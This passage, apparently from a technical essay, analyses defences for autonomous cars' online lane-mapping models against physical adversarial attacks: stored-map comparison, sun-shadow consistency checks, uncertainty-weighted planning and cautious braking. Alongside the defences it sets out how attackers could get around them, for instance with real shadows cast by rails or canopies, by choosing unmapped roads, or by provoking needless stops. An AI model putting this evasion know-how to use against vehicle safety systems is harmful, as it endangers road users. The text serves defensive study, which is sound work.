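| Keep a kerb only if both report it | 19% | 0.25% |

The first combined rule protects against boundary removal but makes boundary injection easier, while the second does the opposite. Rain also causes errors in both detectors at once, so their errors are not independent and the real gains would be smaller. An attacker who knows about the second sensor can attack it too, for instance with false laser echoes or objects shaped to produce misleading scans, although this takes more work than using chalk and is more conspicuous.

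### Comparison with a stored map

If a car can locate itself on a stored map, it can compare the predicted lines with the stored ones and look for kerbs that have vanished or appeared. This helps because a map made last month doesn't contain today's shadows. It is probably the strongest check on the list where such a map exists, though none of the studies discussed here tests it against an attack. Models that take a navigation map or a satellite image as an extra input merge the sources, as a fused model merges sensors, instead of checking one against the other.

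The trouble begins when the maps disagree, because the road may really have changed. Suppose 1 in 1,000 stretches of road has changed since the survey, and the online model makes a serious error on 1 in 100. Then the stored map is right in

$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{0.999 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 91\%$$

of disagreements, and the car should usually trust it. In an area with roadworks, where perhaps half the stretches have changed, the same calculation gives 1%. The identical alarm now means that the stored map is out of date. A car would need recent reports of roadworks, or some other evidence, to know which situation it is in.

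A stored map protects better against attacks that remove a boundary from the live map than against attacks that inject one. If the live map lacks a kerb that the stored map shows, the car can keep to the kerb anyway, and may lose only the use of a newly opened lane. Ignoring a boundary that appears only in the live map could be fatal, because it may be a new barrier around a trench.

The check also needs an accurate vehicle position. Satellite navigation alone can be off by several metres, so many systems refine it by matching visible road markings to the stored map. An attack that shifts or hides those markings could therefore disturb both the position estimate and the comparison that depends on it.

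If the cars' own reports update the stored maps, a misleading mark could corrupt those maps too. When a hundred cars running the same model pass the mark, all of them may report the same false line, and a majority vote would confirm it. Checking against a stored map also isn't possible on roads without a current one, so an informed attacker would choose such a road.

### Shadows and the position of the sun

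The time of day and the car's position determine where the sun stands. If $e$ is its height above the horizon as an angle, and $u$ is the horizontal direction towards it (of length 1), a point at height $h$ above the ground position $p$ casts its shadow at

$$p - \frac{h}{\tan e}\,u$$

A program could find dark regions on the road, convert them to bird's-eye view, and test whether an object stands where it could cast them as shadows.

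This might work quite well for a generated image, because MIRAGE doesn't account for the sun's position and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't force shadows to match between cameras. Checking the overlap between cameras would probably expose some of these images too.

A check for physical consistency can expose a tampered image or a painted imitation of a shadow, but it can't catch a real shadow that misleads the model. If an attacker puts up a canopy, the sun casts the shadow, so it has the right direction, the right length and the same position in every camera. A real puddle passes the check for the same reason.

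A program that checks shadows against the sun's position can still accept fake ones. A horizontal rail three metres above the road and parallel to the lane casts a shadow parallel to the lane wherever the sun is, because the shadow of each point on the rail is offset by the same distance in the same direction. A dark line along the lane could therefore always be a real shadow, even if the cameras can't see what cast it. The program can reject such a line only if it can rule out that anything nearby cast it.

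A better test is to check whether a detected boundary moves over time. That rail's shadow falls up to 3.6 metres to the side when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, and up to 5.2 metres at 30 degrees. Kerbs and painted lines don't move, so a detected boundary that has shifted by 1.5 metres since the morning must be false. This test requires several visits at different hours, by one car or a fleet, so it can't protect the first car to arrive. It would also miss chalk marks, because they don't move.

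A shadow check may be more useful as one clue among several than as a reason to reject the image. If a predicted kerb coincides with the edge of a shadow and the LiDAR data show no step there, there is good reason to doubt that the kerb is real.

### Uncertainty and cautious driving

Lou and colleagues note that the planning modules of commercial systems rarely validate the map they receive. A planner that accounted for the mapping model's uncertainty could at least avoid the worst consequences of an error.

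A map model's doubts are hard to measure, since MapTR was less uncertain about the forks it had wrongly straightened than about the asymmetric roads it drew. The result might differ for shadows and wet roads, but nobody has reported the same measurement for MIRAGE's scenes.

A simpler change is to stop discarding weak detections. The planner in the MIRAGE study ignores boundaries that score below 0.3 and charges the full 200 per cell for the rest. Suppose the charge rose with the score $p$ instead:

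$$c = 1 + 199\,p$$

An attack that lowers a kerb's score from 0.45 to 0.25 deletes the kerb from the original planner's map. Under this rule, the planner still applies a penalty of about 51 for crossing it, equivalent to a detour of about 12 metres, so it rejects many short cuts across the kerb. To reduce the penalty to 5, the attacker has to push the score down to 0.02, which takes a further drop of 2.8 in the raw score.

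The same rule also lets in more false map elements. Most of MapTR's 50 slots are idle, and each one that scores 0.05 now adds a weak barrier with a cost of 11 somewhere on the map. A few of these across the lane could divert the path on a clear road.

How sure should a car be before it brakes? If hitting a real barrier is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing, it should stop whenever the probability of a barrier exceeds

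$$\frac{1}{1 + 100} \approx 1\%$$

So it would stop for many barriers that aren't there. Needless stops are dangerous too. A monitor that checks the map twice a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would stop the car about every 83 minutes. Waiting for three alarms in a row filters out random errors, but not errors caused by a shadow, which is still there at the third check. It also delays a real stop by a second, or 14 metres at 50 km/h.

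Slowing down is often a better response than stopping. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 6 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. At the lower speed, the car also captures more frames over the same stretch of road and sees a doubtful line from more angles before it has to decide.

A car that brakes whenever its sensors, frames or maps disagree is open to a new attack. An attacker can stop it with any disturbance that makes the map look doubtful, without injecting a convincing boundary.
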